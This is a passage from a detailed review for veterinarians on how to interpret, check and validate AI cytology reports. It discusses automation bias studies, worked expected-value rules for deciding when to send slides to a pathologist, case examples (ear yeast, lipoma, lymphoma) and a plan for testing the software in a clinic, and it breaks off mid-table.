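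The confidence ratings are more convincing than the weights. When two numbers are close, it is very hard to work out from an equation which one a person followed. The researchers also chose the cases partly by the final answer and, for the agreeing group only, required the final estimate to be wrong in the same direction as the other two. That selection could have produced some of the difference.

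A study of middle-ear infections cited by Rosbach and colleagues had a similar result. When the AI result matched a doctor's wrong diagnosis, hardly any of the doctors changed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study.

Agreement from a second opinion justifies more confidence only if the two opinions could have gone wrong separately. Suppose a vet is right about 80% of slides and the software about 90%, on a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 72% of slides and both are wrong on 2%, so when they agree, they are right 97% of the time. Now suppose that poor staining misleads both, and they are wrong together on 8% of slides. They are then right together on 78%, so when they agree, they are right 91% of the time, barely more often than the software alone.

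#### How far the results apply to a clinic

These three papers report one experiment, so their results don't confirm each other independently. The participants looked at tissue on a website, without a case history or any other view of the slide, and no patient depended on the answer, so they may have taken less care than usual. They also gave a percentage, whereas an AI report on a lump gives a diagnosis, and a vet can't choose a midpoint between a histiocytoma and a mast cell tumour. The time pressure in the experiment came from a ten-second countdown, whereas vets feel it from a full waiting room.

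We therefore can't use the 7% figure to predict how many wrong reports vets will accept. It is similar to the 6–11% in earlier medical studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite, but those rates also depend on how often the computer was wrong. Software that made no mistakes would produce a rate of zero, however much people trusted it.

### When clinicians make too little of good advice

Participants in Rosbach's experiment followed the AI across the 25% threshold only 67 times, and the researchers describe them as largely unwilling to take advice that contradicted their own judgement. A much larger experiment with radiologists shows more clearly what clinicians lose by rejecting such advice.

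Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, hired 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible disease, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would treat it or follow it up. Five specialist radiologists provided the reference standard. The main results cover two broad types of finding, shadows in the lungs and abnormalities in or around the heart.

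The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of about two-thirds of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying the AI. They did take its predictions into account, since the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their accuracy didn't improve, and their average distance from the reference standard was about 23 percentage points with or without the AI. Adding the clinical history cut this distance by 5%. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI, or seven seconds more on a reading of just over two and a half minutes.

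On average, the AI had no effect on radiologists' performance, but it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when its prediction was close to 0% or 100%, and worse when it was in the middle. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure when they read the X-ray alone, but harmed those who had been nearly certain that a disease was absent. The second group was much larger, so its small losses cancelled out the gains.

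#### Underweighting and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. The model uses odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(own odds)

*L* is how many times more likely the AI's output would be if the disease were present than if it were absent, given what the person has already seen. A person who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. If *b* is below *d*, the person gives the AI too little weight compared with their own reading.

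Suppose a vet thinks there is an even chance that a lump is a mast cell tumour (odds of 1). The software flags mast cells, which it does nine times as often for mast cell tumours as for other lumps. If the vet and the software rely on unrelated evidence, the final odds should be 9, or a probability of 90%. A vet with *b* = 0.5 would reach odds of 3, or 75%, which is too cautious but still an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if a person's only mistake is to give the AI too little weight, its advice can't make decisions worse on average.

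In the experiment, the AI made some decisions worse, so the radiologists must have been making another mistake. In the best-fitting model, they gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

The same could happen with a cytology slide. Suppose the software flagged the slide because of the same purple granules the vet had noticed. The vet has already taken the granules into account, so the flag is weaker evidence, with *L* at perhaps 2 instead of 9. The correct probability is then 67%. A vet who ignores the overlap and gives the software half weight still ends up at 75%. This vet trusts the software too little in general but too much in this case, so advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, wouldn't solve the problem.

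These results seem to conflict with the overall improvement in Rosbach's experiment, but the tasks were different. People are poor at judging the percentage of cells in an image, while radiologists diagnose chest X-rays every day. Agarwal and colleagues also varied the order of the conditions, so practice is less likely to have affected their comparison.

### What decides whether the software helps

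Software can improve a vet's diagnoses only on slides where the two disagree. The change in the number of correct diagnoses is

*gain* = *c* × *S* − *w* × *V*

where *S* is the number of slides that only the software gets right, *V* is the number that only the vet gets right, *c* is the share of correct advice the vet accepts in those disagreements, and *w* is the share of wrong advice.

In this hypothetical example, a vet working alone would diagnose 750 of 1,000 slides correctly. Good software gets 850 right, of which the vet also gets 670 right and gets 180 wrong. The software is wrong on 80 slides that the vet gets right, and both are wrong on the other 70. If the software did worse on another clinic's stain and got only 660 right, it would be right on 90 slides that the vet gets wrong and wrong on 180 that the vet gets right. The table gives the number of correct diagnoses in each case.

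| What the vet does when the two disagree | Good software | Poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores every report | 750 | 750 |
| Accepts every report | 850 | 660 |
| Accepts half, whether right or wrong | 800 | 705 |
| Accepts 80% of right and 20% of wrong reports | 878 | 786 |
| Accepts 30% of right and 60% of wrong reports | 756 | 669 |

The figures are invented, but they show why advice can help in one experiment but not in another. A fixed level of trust that works well with good software does harm with poor software. Only a vet who can tell right reports from wrong ones does better than both the software and a vet working alone.

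Like percent agreement, the total number of correct diagnoses treats all mistakes as equal. If software helps a vet correctly identify 20 cysts that the vet had called histiocytomas, but also leads the vet to miss five mast cell tumours that they would have recognised, the total rises by 15 even though the dogs are worse off overall.

When the AI and the clinician misread a slide in the same way, neither accepting nor overruling the report will correct the error. Catching these errors requires a trigger for further review that doesn't depend on disagreement, such as a fast-growing lump.

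### Testing the usual remedies

Casu, the medical officer of a company that makes pathology software, recommends several ways to reduce automation bias but gives no trial results for them. Rosbach's and Agarwal's teams ran experiments that weren't mainly designed to compare remedies, but parts of them are relevant to most of the usual proposals.

#### Recording one's own reading first

Casu suggests that pathologists write down their own assessment before they see the software's answer. A vet who does this should be less likely to anchor on that answer. The vet can also see when the two assessments disagree, which is a good reason to check the slide.

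Assessing a case before seeing the AI's result may not be enough to make clinicians use the advice well. In one part of Agarwal's experiment, radiologists did this, and the AI's effect on their accuracy was similar to that in the other parts. The parts differed in other ways, so this wasn't a direct test of assessing the case first, but it gives no sign of a large benefit.

Recording a first reading could also make a vet more reluctant to abandon a wrong answer. It can't prevent false confirmation, where an incorrect report matches a wrong view the vet already holds. If a vet writes "histiocytoma" and then reads the same diagnosis in the report, the note may make the agreement look more convincing than it is.

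#### Showing uncertainty

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw a probability for each disease instead of a yes or no, so they could tell when the AI was unsure. They still did worse when the AI gave intermediate probabilities than when they had no AI. A radiologist who was rightly confident that a lung was normal might shift their own estimate towards an AI prediction of 50%.

The experiment didn't compare probabilities with plain answers, so showing probabilities may still be better than hiding the doubt. But the result suggests that an uncertain report can be worse than no report, which supports letting the software abstain, provided its low scores identify the doubtful slides.

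#### Explanations

All participants in Rosbach's experiment could see example cells and coloured dots when they worked with the AI, and 38 correct estimates still became wrong. The experiment had no comparison group that saw only the number, so we can't tell whether these explanations reduced the errors or, as the researchers think possible, increased trust in the AI.

Marzahl's experiment is a stronger warning for a vet who relies on a gallery of cells, because it shows that people who can see the evidence may not judge it independently. The experts could examine every labeled cell, yet they left most of the false mitotic figures in place.

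People may also use explanations selectively. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which participants decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Participants used the AI's explanations to justify what they had already decided, but didn't change their minds when the explanations contradicted that decision.

#### Forced pauses

A clinic could require vets to wait, or to answer a question about the cells, before finalizing a report. Rosbach and colleagues recommend that researchers test such measures. In their own comparison, which is only weak evidence about the effect of extra time, participants relied on the AI less without the countdown but changed correct estimates to wrong ones just as often. The radiologists in Agarwal's study had no time limit and took longer with the AI, but were no more accurate on average.

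More time might help if the vet spends it on a specific task, such as looking for cells that don't fit the report, but neither experiment tested that.

#### Training, error rates and rewards

Agarwal and colleagues told the radiologists how the AI had been developed and how well it performed on various diseases compared with radiologists. The radiologists also saw 50 example cases with the AI's predictions and had to answer eight questions correctly before starting. This is much more training than most people get with new software, but it didn't teach them to combine the AI's evidence with their own correctly.

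Since everyone received this training, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The examples also weren't chosen to teach the AI's typical failures. Casu recommends training on cases where the software is plainly wrong, which might work better because it would give people a pattern to look for. Being told that the software tends to label pale mast cells as histiocytes, for example, would help a vet much more than being told that it's right 90% of the time.

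Agarwal and colleagues tested one remedy by offering a randomly chosen group of the radiologists a possible $120 bonus for accuracy, worth more than 20% of the base payment. The offer had no significant effect, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors, and telling vets to take more care probably won't remove them.

#### Giving the person different evidence

The only addition that clearly improved the radiologists' accuracy was the clinical history, which the AI hadn't used. It gave them evidence largely separate from the AI's, unlike a second look at the same image. A vet has similar evidence in the animal's age, how the lump feels, how fast it has grown and whether the needle reached its middle. A conflict between this evidence and the report is more informative than the vet's agreement with the software about the same few cells.

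Agarwal and colleagues also used their data to work out who should read each case. The best arrangement usually gave a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. The abstract of the paper's November 2025 revision keeps this conclusion, but says it holds unless radiologists' mistakes in using the AI can be corrected. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the paper, and the physician Eric Topol have also argued for clearly separating the work of AI from that of radiologists.

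FocalPoint divides the work in a similar way by marking some slides "no further review", and the MAVARIC trial measured how many lesions those slides contained. A veterinary clinic that lets software handle some lumps alone is accepting those reports without knowing how many lesions they miss, unless it has similar figures. Sending difficult samples to a pathologist is safer. The AI report is also less likely to anchor the pathologist's opinion if the pathologist reads the slide first.

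### Loss of skill

Relying on software may also make people worse at reading slides without it. A vet who stops examining smears gets less practice, and a new graduate may never learn to do it well. Casu writes that researchers have documented loss of skill in radiology, colonoscopy and computational pathology, but doesn't name the studies or give any measurements.

The experiments by Marzahl's, Rosbach's and Agarwal's teams can't show whether people lose skill through regular use of the software. They compared people with and without computer help, which measures only its immediate effect. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test people without the software before they start using it and again after months of regular use. They would also need a similar group that never used it, because accuracy can change for other reasons, such as a harder set of slides.

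A vet who examines fewer slides may lose skill, becoming less able to recognise a wrong report and increasingly inclined to accept it. In Rosbach's experiment, people with less experience moved further towards the AI's answer. The risk is plausible, but the experiment compared different people rather than following anyone as their skills changed.

A clinic would find it hard to notice a small loss in a vet's unaided accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 80%, it would need about 900 slides with known diagnoses from before the change and another 900 from after it. About 70 from each period would be enough to detect a fall from 85% to 65%, but by then the vet would be misreading more than a third of the slides.

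## Deciding in a single case

A vet who receives an AI report needs to know how likely it is to be wrong for this animal. That depends on how accurate the software is and how common the disease is among similar animals. Whether to run another test depends on this likelihood, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the test would reveal the mistake.

### What a report means for one animal

A vet needs to know the negative predictive value, the probability that an animal with a negative report doesn't have the disease, as well as the positive predictive value, the share of positive reports that are right. Suppose software that checks lumps for cancer has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The table shows its results for two groups of 1,000 lumps. In one group 30% of the lumps are cancerous, and in the other, perhaps firm lumps that have grown quickly, 70% are. All the figures are illustrative.

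| | 30% cancerous | 70% cancerous |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 270 | 630 |
| Cancers missed | 30 | 70 |
| Harmless lumps cleared | 630 | 270 |
| Harmless lumps flagged | 70 | 30 |
| Chance of cancer after a negative report | 30 of 660 (4.5%) | 70 of 340 (20.6%) |
| Chance of cancer after a positive report | 270 of 340 (79.4%) | 630 of 660 (95.5%) |

The software misses one cancer in ten in both groups, but a negative report is more than four times as likely to be wrong in the second. If *p* is the share of such lumps that are cancerous, the chance of cancer after a negative report is

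*r* = *p*(1 − sensitivity) / [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

The calculation is easier in odds. With this software, a negative report divides the odds of cancer by nine, and a positive report multiplies them by nine. Odds of 7 to 3 become 7 to 27 after a negative report, which is a 20.6% probability of cancer.

*Evaluation of cytological diagnostic accuracy for canine splenic neoplasms* gives a real example, in which people rather than AI read the slides. Histology found a tumour in 56 of 78 spleens. The cytologists reported a tumour in 37 samples and were right about 36 of them. They reported no tumour in the other 41, but 20 of those spleens had one. A negative reading was therefore right only about half the time, even though specificity was 95%.

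Specificity leaves out diseased animals that test negative, which are the ones a vet needs to worry about, so high specificity is not a reason to trust a negative result. *Association Between Cytological and Histopathological Diagnoses of Neoplastic and Non-Neoplastic Lesions*, a study of 103 mouth lesions in dogs and cats, makes this mistake when it argues that its high specificity shows its negative results were true negatives.

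### When another step is worth taking

Let *r* be the chance that the report is wrong, *q* the chance that a further step would reveal the mistake, *L* the harm avoided by finding it, and *c* the cost of the step, including the fee, the delay and any discomfort to the animal. The step is worth taking when

*r* × *q* × *L* > *c*

*L* and *c* can be in any unit as long as they share it. Here a missed cancer counts as 100 and a pathologist's reading counts as 5, so the vet would order up to 20 readings to prevent one missed cancer. These values, like those for *q*, are made up, and a clinic has to choose its own.

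| Negative report on a lump | Possible step | *r* | *q* | *c* | *r* × *q* × *L* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of such lumps cancerous, good slide | Check the slide | 4.5% | 0.8 | 5 | 3.6 | Accept the report |
| 70% cancerous, good slide | Check the slide | 20.6% | 0.8 | 5 | 16.5 | Check |
| 70% cancerous, nearly empty slide | Check the slide | 20.6% | 0.1 | 5 | 2.1 | Don't bother |
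| 70% cancerous, nearly empty slide | New aspirate | 20.6% | 0.7 | 10 | 14.4 | Sample again |

A pathologist can't find tumour cells that aren't on the slide, so *q* is very low when the slide is nearly empty. A new aspirate costs twice as much but is worth it because it could collect the missing cells. The true value of *r* would also be higher than 20.6% on such a slide because the software had so few cells to analyse, which strengthens the case for a new sample.

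If more than one step passes the test, the best is the one whose benefit exceeds its cost by the most. For the good slide in the second row, a new aspirate would also pass, with a benefit of 14.4 and a cost of 10. But its surplus of 4.4 is smaller than the 11.5 from checking the slide.

The vet only has to judge whether *r* is high enough to make checking worthwhile, which doesn't require a precise estimate. With *q* at 0.8, *L* at 100 and *c* at 5, checking is worthwhile whenever *r* is above 6.25%. For software with 90% sensitivity and specificity, *r* exceeds that when more than 37.5% of such lumps are cancerous.

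The calculation changes after each step. If the pathologist agrees with the negative report in the second row, the chance of cancer falls from 20.6% to 4.9%. A biopsy that would reveal 95% of the remaining mistakes is then worth 4.7, so it wouldn't be justified at a cost of 30. This assumes the needle reached the lump. If it missed, both readings were of the wrong tissue.

The expected harm from checking also has to include false alarms. A pathologist may overrule a correct report, and the dog may then have surgery it doesn't need. If this happened with 2% of correct reports and caused a harm of 20 each time, it would add about 0.4 to the expected harm from checking.

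### An order for the questions

A vet can use four questions to reach a decision without calculating anything:

1. Is the sample adequate? If the slide is nearly empty or most of the cells have burst, sample again. If the second sample also fails, biopsy the lump.
2. Did the developers test the software on this type of lesion? If not, send the slide to a pathologist whatever the AI report contains. If cytology itself is unreliable for that lesion, biopsy it.
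3. Does the finding fit the history, the examination and what the vet wrote down before opening the report? If not, check the slide. If the cells can't explain the lump, sample again, and biopsy if the second sample doesn't explain it either.
4. What will the vet do because of the result? If the plan is to wait or give mild treatment, and a mistake would show at a recheck, accept the report and book the recheck. If a mistake could do serious harm before anyone noticed, send the slide to a pathologist. If treatment depends on the tumour's grade, biopsy.

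The vet should first check that the sample is adequate, because a report on an empty slide can fit the history by chance. If the sample is inadequate or inconclusive, the next step depends on why. Lara Garcia, in a talk for IDEXX on canine lymphoma, presented a scheme for lymph node samples that don't give a diagnosis. If the needle collected fat, salivary gland or blood, the vet should ask whether the lump is really a node and repeat the sample. If the cells have burst, better technique and more slides may help. If the image is good but still inconclusive, another aspirate is unlikely to give a diagnosis, and the vet should consider removing the node for histology. In the rule, *q* for a new aspirate is therefore high when the sampling failed and low when a good sample was still inconclusive.

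Mammary tumours show why some lesions should go to biopsy. *Diagnostic efficacy of smear cytology and Robinson's cytological grading* reports how people classified smears from 73 canine mammary tumours, 55 of them malignant. They recognised 53 of the 55, a sensitivity of 96.4%. Yet two of the 12 tumours they called benign were malignant, and eight of the 61 they called malignant were benign. Clinician's Brief recommends that a pathologist read smears from these tumours, but even a good reading would leave considerable doubt about whether a tumour was benign.

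The third question applies when a report describes the cells correctly but not the lesion. The study of mouth lesions includes a melanoma that looked like an abscess and a mast cell tumour that looked like a pool of blood. The researchers suggest the samples came from inflamed or bleeding areas without tumour cells. Whitbread and colleagues consider histology essential when the cytology doesn't match the clinical picture.

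The main guidance for deciding in a single case comes from the American Animal Hospital Association (AAHA). *Section 3* of its 2026 oncology guidelines, on diagnosis, recommends sending cytology samples to a clinical pathologist in most cases. AAHA's *Indications for In-Clinic Versus Diagnostic Laboratory Cytologic Examination* (2025) lists examples of when to use each option. A reading in the clinic can be enough if the vet is confident of the diagnosis, the owner has little money, the lump is fatty, or the vet already knows enough to plan a biopsy. A pathologist should read the slide if the vet is unsure of the cell type or whether it is malignant, if the details affect treatment, or if no other test will be done before treatment.

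These guidelines are not a required standard of care. They describe readings by people, so "the clinician is confident" means a clinician who has looked at the cells, and an AI report with a high confidence score doesn't meet that condition. Zoetis is one of the guidelines' sponsors, and AAHA discloses that one contributor sat on a Zoetis advisory board and another received fees from the company. Zoetis sells both AI reports and pathologists' readings, so it isn't obvious which of the two its interest would favor.

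### Yeast in an ear swab

A spaniel has a red, itchy, waxy ear for the first time. The clinic runs a swab through the inVue Dx, which reports a moderate amount of yeast and no rod-shaped bacteria ("rods").

The vet first needs to know whether the swab was good enough. IDEXX tells users to compare the results with the images, because too much material can crowd the view and suppress the results, while too little may not represent the ear. According to IDEXX's guide for Taiwan, a dash in the report means the analyser withheld a result, perhaps because of debris or badly degraded cells. A vet who reads the dash as "none found" could miss an infection.

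IDEXX has tested the analyser on ears, but the results are hard to apply to one dog. In the IDEXX white paper *Performance of the IDEXX inVue Dx Cellular Analyser in Dogs and Cats*, Yore, Drake and colleagues compared it with a dermatology service's readings of 157 ear samples. The correlation for yeast was 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They argue that people agree about as poorly with each other when reading ear and skin slides. In one study they cite, dermatologists and residents agreed on the amount of round bacteria only 64.6% of the time, even though a difference of one grade counted as agreement.

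In a second test, the analyser found microbes in 49 of 51 clearly diseased ears (96%) and gave an acceptable result in five of six healthy ones (83%). With only six healthy ears, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 36% to nearly 100%. Yore and colleagues also left out ears with mild signs, the ones a vet would find hardest to judge.

They also counted "few" yeast or round bacteria as infection in a diseased ear but as normal in a healthy one. This is medically reasonable, because healthy ears contain some yeast, but it means that part of the accuracy came from examining the ear. If "few" had counted as infection in both, specificity would have been four out of six. The 96% is the sensitivity for finding any microbe, not for yeast specifically. The test used software version 5.4.5, and IDEXX has since advertised an update with better yeast sensitivity, so the figures may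 not apply to the version a clinic is using.

A mistake here usually does little harm. Woodward writes in *Otitis Externa in Animals* that yeast infections of the ear typically respond well to topical treatment. Most commercial ear products combine an antifungal, an antibiotic and a steroid, so a vet who mistakes round bacteria for yeast may well prescribe the same product. Woodward also recommends repeating the examination and cytology every week or two until the infection clears, which gives the vet another chance to notice an error.

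Suppose the report has a 20% chance of being wrong, a stained slide would reveal half of the mistakes, a mistake costs 10 units, and the slide costs 5. The slide is worth only 1 unit (0.2 × 0.5 × 10), so the vet can accept the report. By the same calculation, a quick look at the images is worthwhile if it costs less than 1. IDEXX's guide advises against comparing the analyser with a glass slide because the results won't fully match. For anyone who does compare them, it recommends using the same swab for both and notes that whichever is prepared first usually gets more of the material.

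The answer changes if the ear is ulcerated and has a slimy green discharge. Woodward associates these signs with *Pseudomonas*, a rod-shaped bacterium that resists many antibiotics, so a report of yeast alone wouldn't fit them. With a 40% chance of error and a harm of 40, the slide is worth 8, so the vet should make one.

If there are rods, the University of Melbourne's *Companion Animal Medical Guidelines* recommend a culture to find out which antibiotics will work. Woodward considers cultures unnecessary in most cases, because ear drops deliver far more antibiotic than the laboratory test uses. But Woodward does use a culture to choose the drug for chronic *Pseudomonas* infections, and the Melbourne guidelines also recommend one for chronic disease or a poor response to treatment.

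The vet still has to look for the eardrum whatever the report contains, because a swab can't show whether it is intact. Clinician's Brief's *Clinical Suite* warns about cleaning products that can damage hearing when the eardrum isn't visible.

### A soft lump with no suspicious cells

An eight-year-old Labrador has a soft, movable lump under the skin of the chest. The AI report shows no suspicious cells.

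The vet first has to find out which conditions the software was designed to detect. AI Masses may report fat consistent with a lipoma, while the inVue's first aspirate test detects only mast cell tumours. Suppose 100 lumps include ten mast cell tumours, ten other cancers and 80 harmless lumps. A mast cell test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be negative for one of the mast cell tumours, nine of the other cancers and 72 of the harmless lumps. After a negative result, the chance of a mast cell tumour is 1.2%, but the chance of any cancer is 12.2%. An owner told only that the test was negative will probably think the chance of cancer is closer to the first figure.

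If the report came from AI Masses and the needle reached the middle, fat is a convincing explanation for a soft lump that hasn't changed in a year. AAHA lists lipomas among the lesions that cytology often diagnoses definitively, and it accepts an in-clinic reading for fatty lumps, which may yield few cells. If 5% of such lumps are cancerous, a negative report from the software in the first table leaves a 0.6% chance of cancer. At that risk, a pathologist's reading is worth about 0.5 and costs 5. The vet can accept the report, measure the lump, record its position and see the dog again in a few months, since no histology will follow to expose a mistake.

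If the lump is instead firm and has doubled in size since the spring, the same finding of normal fat doesn't explain it. Checking the slide would probably only confirm that the cells are fat, so the vet should take a new aspirate from several parts of the lump. If that also yields only fat, the next step is a biopsy. dvm360 (2026), summarising the AAHA guidelines, likewise recommends biopsy when an aspirate is inconclusive, instead of assuming how the tumour will behave.

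### Enlarged lymph nodes reported as lymphoma

A dog has several enlarged lymph nodes, and AI Masses reports findings suggestive of large-cell lymphoma. The owner wants to start chemotherapy this week.

The choice of lymph node affects how far to trust the sample. Clinician's Brief's *Canine Multicentric Lymphoma* recommends the popliteal nodes, behind the knees, and advises against those under the jaw, which drain the mouth and may be reacting to something there. Lymphoma cells are fragile, so a speaker quoted by dvm360 (2025) urges vets to stain and look at one slide in the clinic to check that the sample is usable before sending the others.

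Large-cell lymphoma is on the AI Masses list, and cytology usually identifies it easily. A Vet Times article on canine lymphomas describes the difficult cases as early lymphoma, which can resemble a reactive node, and lymphomas with small or intermediate-sized cells. AI Masses has no profile for those small-cell types, so a report of "reactive" in a dog with persistently enlarged nodes deserves more suspicion than a report of large-cell lymphoma.

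The finding fits this dog, so the decision depends on what will be done with the result. If 70% of such dogs have lymphoma and the software has 90% sensitivity and specificity, a positive report has a 4.5% chance of being wrong. A dog without lymphoma could then go through months of toxic treatment while its real disease goes untreated, or its owner could choose euthanasia. In the spleen study, the only false positive was a bacterial infection reported as lymphoma. Chemotherapy could be dangerous for a dog with such an infection because it weakens the immune system.

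If that harm counts as 300 and a pathologist would catch 90% of the mistakes, the reading is worth 12.3 and costs 5. Skipping it would make sense only if positive reports were right more than 98% of the time. Neal and colleagues describe a research model that diagnosed lymphoma from photographs of canine lymph node samples with 97.14% accuracy. Accuracy isn't a predictive value, but even if a commercial system's positive reports were right that often, a pathologist should read the slide before chemotherapy.

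Experts differ on whether the dog also needs a biopsy. Whitbread and colleagues generally advise histology, where possible, before expensive or life-threatening treatment, so under their advice the dog would need one. VIN's *Canine Lymphoma* lists the minimum workup for lymphoma as cytology to confirm the diagnosis, a blood count, a chemistry panel and a urine test. This lymphoma-specific advice makes more sense for a typical large-cell lymphoma, where a biopsy would add cost and delay but seldom change the diagnosis. If the pathologist is unsure, Clinician's Brief recommends removing a whole node for histology.

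Another test, PARR, detects signs that the lymphocytes all descend from one cell, as they do in lymphoma. VIN's *Update on Malignant Lymphoma in Dogs* reports high specificity and a sensitivity of about 70–90%. PARR is therefore useful for checking a doubtful report of "reactive", because *q*, the chance of revealing a missed lymphoma, is about 0.7 to 0.9.

PARR is much less useful for checking a report that is probably right. Suppose 950 of 1,000 dogs reported as having lymphoma really have it, and PARR has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%. It will be negative for 190 of the dogs with lymphoma and 48 of those without it. About 80% of the dogs with a negative PARR would have lymphoma, so a negative result wouldn't prove that the AI report was wrong.

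The vet should also decide before sampling whether to find out if the lymphoma comes from B cells or T cells. In course notes, the Illinois State Veterinary Medical Association (ISVMA, 2021) calls this generally unnecessary for treatment but helpful for estimating survival. The speaker quoted by dvm360 says it drives treatment decisions, while AAHA says it may change the prognosis or treatment. Flow cytometry, one of the better methods for finding out, needs live cells, which a dried slide doesn't provide, so the vet may have to collect an extra sample at the same visit.

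### Whether to check every slide

Some clinics might prefer to have a person check every slide. The best argument for this simpler policy is that vets can't know *r* without knowing how accurate the software is, and the makers haven't published sensitivity figures for lumps. In the table of possible steps, the vet accepted a negative report when 30% of such lumps were cancerous. That decision is right only if sensitivity is above 86%. If sensitivity is 75%, the chance of cancer after a negative report is 10.6% and checking is worth 8.5, so the vet should check.

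A fixed policy also removes the temptation to choose convenient values. Without one, a busy vet can persuade themselves that a lump looks harmless, then use the rule to justify accepting the report.

The argument against requiring a pathologist's check is that it adds a fee, and owners' budgets are limited. AAHA advises vets not to spend most of a small budget on diagnosis and leave little for treatment. A compulsory fee could also lead some owners to refuse the aspirate. Suppose 30 of 100 lumps are cancerous, the software finds 90% of the cancers and a pathologist finds 95%. The software alone finds 27. If the fee leads ten owners to refuse, and their dogs have the same risk as the rest, the pathologist finds about 26. In this example, the pathologist finds fewer cancers than the software once more than about 5% of owners refuse.

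Zoetis claims that fast testing in the clinic can make owners more willing to agree to tests, but its leaflet gives no figures for this. Even if the claim is true, it is a reason only against requiring owners to pay for a pathologist's reading. If the reading is optional, an owner who declines it can still have the AI report, or the vet can look at the cells.

Delay is a weaker objection to a pathologist's review if the clinic owns a scanner. Penn, in *How artificial intelligence can enhance diagnostic confidence*, contrasts an AI result in minutes with a laboratory result that can take several days. AAHA gives a turnaround of up to two days for cytology and three to seven for histology. Vet Times' *AI Masses* (2026), a Zoetis advertorial, promises a pathologist's review within hours. A wait of a few hours matters if the dog needs sedation for a second sample or the owner lives far away,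 but rarely for a lump that has been there for months. Penn also mentions rural clinics with little access to specialists, but they too can get a remote review if they have a scanner and an internet connection.

Penn, who works for Zoetis, calls AI Masses "not a diagnostic endpoint". Some reports can still be accepted without a pathologist, because the stakes and the risk vary between cases. For the Labrador's soft, stable lump, even software that missed every cancer would leave the chance of cancer at only 5.5%, below the 6.25% at which a check becomes worthwhile. For the dog about to start chemotherapy, a pathologist should read the slide even if the software is excellent. The software's unknown sensitivity matters most in cases between these two, and someone should check those slides until the clinic has measured it.

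## Testing the system in one's own clinic and keeping it under review

A clinic would need its own accuracy figures for lumps even if Zoetis and IDEXX published full ones, because its sampling, staining and mix of animals will differ from those in the makers' tests.

Albert (2025), in *Working out AI validation and implementation*, reports that human medical laboratories are already advised to validate AI tools rigorously, even when the FDA has approved them. In 2026, the College of American Pathologists planned to submit a guide on how to do this.

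Vets have less guidance. The American Society for Veterinary Clinical Pathology (ASVCP) wrote its general quality guideline, *Principles of Quality Assurance and Standards for Veterinary Clinical Pathology*, for users of in-clinic instruments as well as laboratory staff. ASVCP (2019) calls it a minimum standard and refers clinics to a separate guideline on point-of-care testing. Pacholec found that the society's guidelines don't address the particular needs of software that interprets pathology images. Clinics therefore have to adapt general methods. Neal and colleagues outline a suitable one, which involves defining the software's intended use, setting the standard it must meet, testing it, and monitoring it afterwards.

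### A trial run

The intended use should be narrow enough to test. For example, a clinic might use AI Masses on skin lumps in dogs, accept reports of lipoma, cyst or inflammation when the lump is soft and stable, and send everything else to a pathologist. The trial then has to concentrate on the reports the clinic plans to accept.

Next, the clinic should set a limit on the miss rate, which is the share of "nothing suspicious" reports where the lump turns out to be cancer. It should write the limit down before it sees any results, because afterwards it is easy to settle on one the software happens to meet. With the made-up costs used earlier for a single case, checking a slide became worthwhile once more than 6.25% of reports were wrong, so a clinic with those values might choose 6%.

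The clinic can then read a run of cases in parallel:

1. Include every aspirate taken over a fixed period, poor slides too.
2. Have the vet examine the slide and write down a finding before opening the AI report.
3. Send the slide and the case history to the external laboratory without either finding. If the pathologist works from the analyser's own scan, ask the maker whether the AI result is visible.
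4. Compare the findings only when all three are in, and follow up each disagreement until there is a final diagnosis.

Until then the vet should treat the animal according to the most worrying finding, as doctors did in the MAVARIC trial. The log needs only a line per case. These three are invented:

| Lump | Vet | AI report | Laboratory | Final diagnosis | Likely cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
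| Soft, flank | Lipoma | Lipoma | Lipoma | Unchanged after six months | None found |
| Firm, thigh | Unsure | Inflammation | Mast cell tumour | Mast cell tumour on histology | Pale granules, old stain |
| Ear, young dog | Histiocytoma | Mast cell tumour | Histiocytoma | Gone after ten weeks | Software misread good cells |

The last column is the most useful because a clinic can turn what it records there into a rule. For example, Imagyst missed parasite eggs at the edge of the coverslip, so Neal and colleagues suggest setting a fixed volume of material for each slide and having a person examine any slide that exceeds it. Similarly, a clinic that traces a missed mast cell tumour to old stain can change the stain on a schedule.

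If a clinic follows up only the slides on which the software and the laboratory disagree, the software will look more accurate than it is. Suppose the two agree on 90 of 100 slides, and histology shows that the software was right on four of the other ten. Its score rises from 90 to 94, but both may have been wrong on some of the 90, which nobody has rechecked. The clinic should also find out what happened to some of the animals for which the two results agreed.

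A trial of 60 lumps can reveal serious faults but little else. It might include 12 cancers, and even if the software found all 12, its true sensitivity could be as low as 78%.

### Why sending out suspicious cases hides the misses

After the trial, most clinics will probably send the laboratory only the slides that worry them. This is sensible for the individual animals, but clinics will learn almost nothing from it about cancers the system misses.

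In another example with invented numbers, a clinic aspirates 500 lumps a year, of which 100 are cancers. It sends every flagged slide to the laboratory and accepts every negative report. Then it changes its stain, and the software starts to miss cells it used to detect.

| | Year before the change | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless lumps flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Flags the laboratory confirmed | 90 of 110 (82%) | 60 of 68 (88%) |
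| Cancers missed | 10 | 40 |
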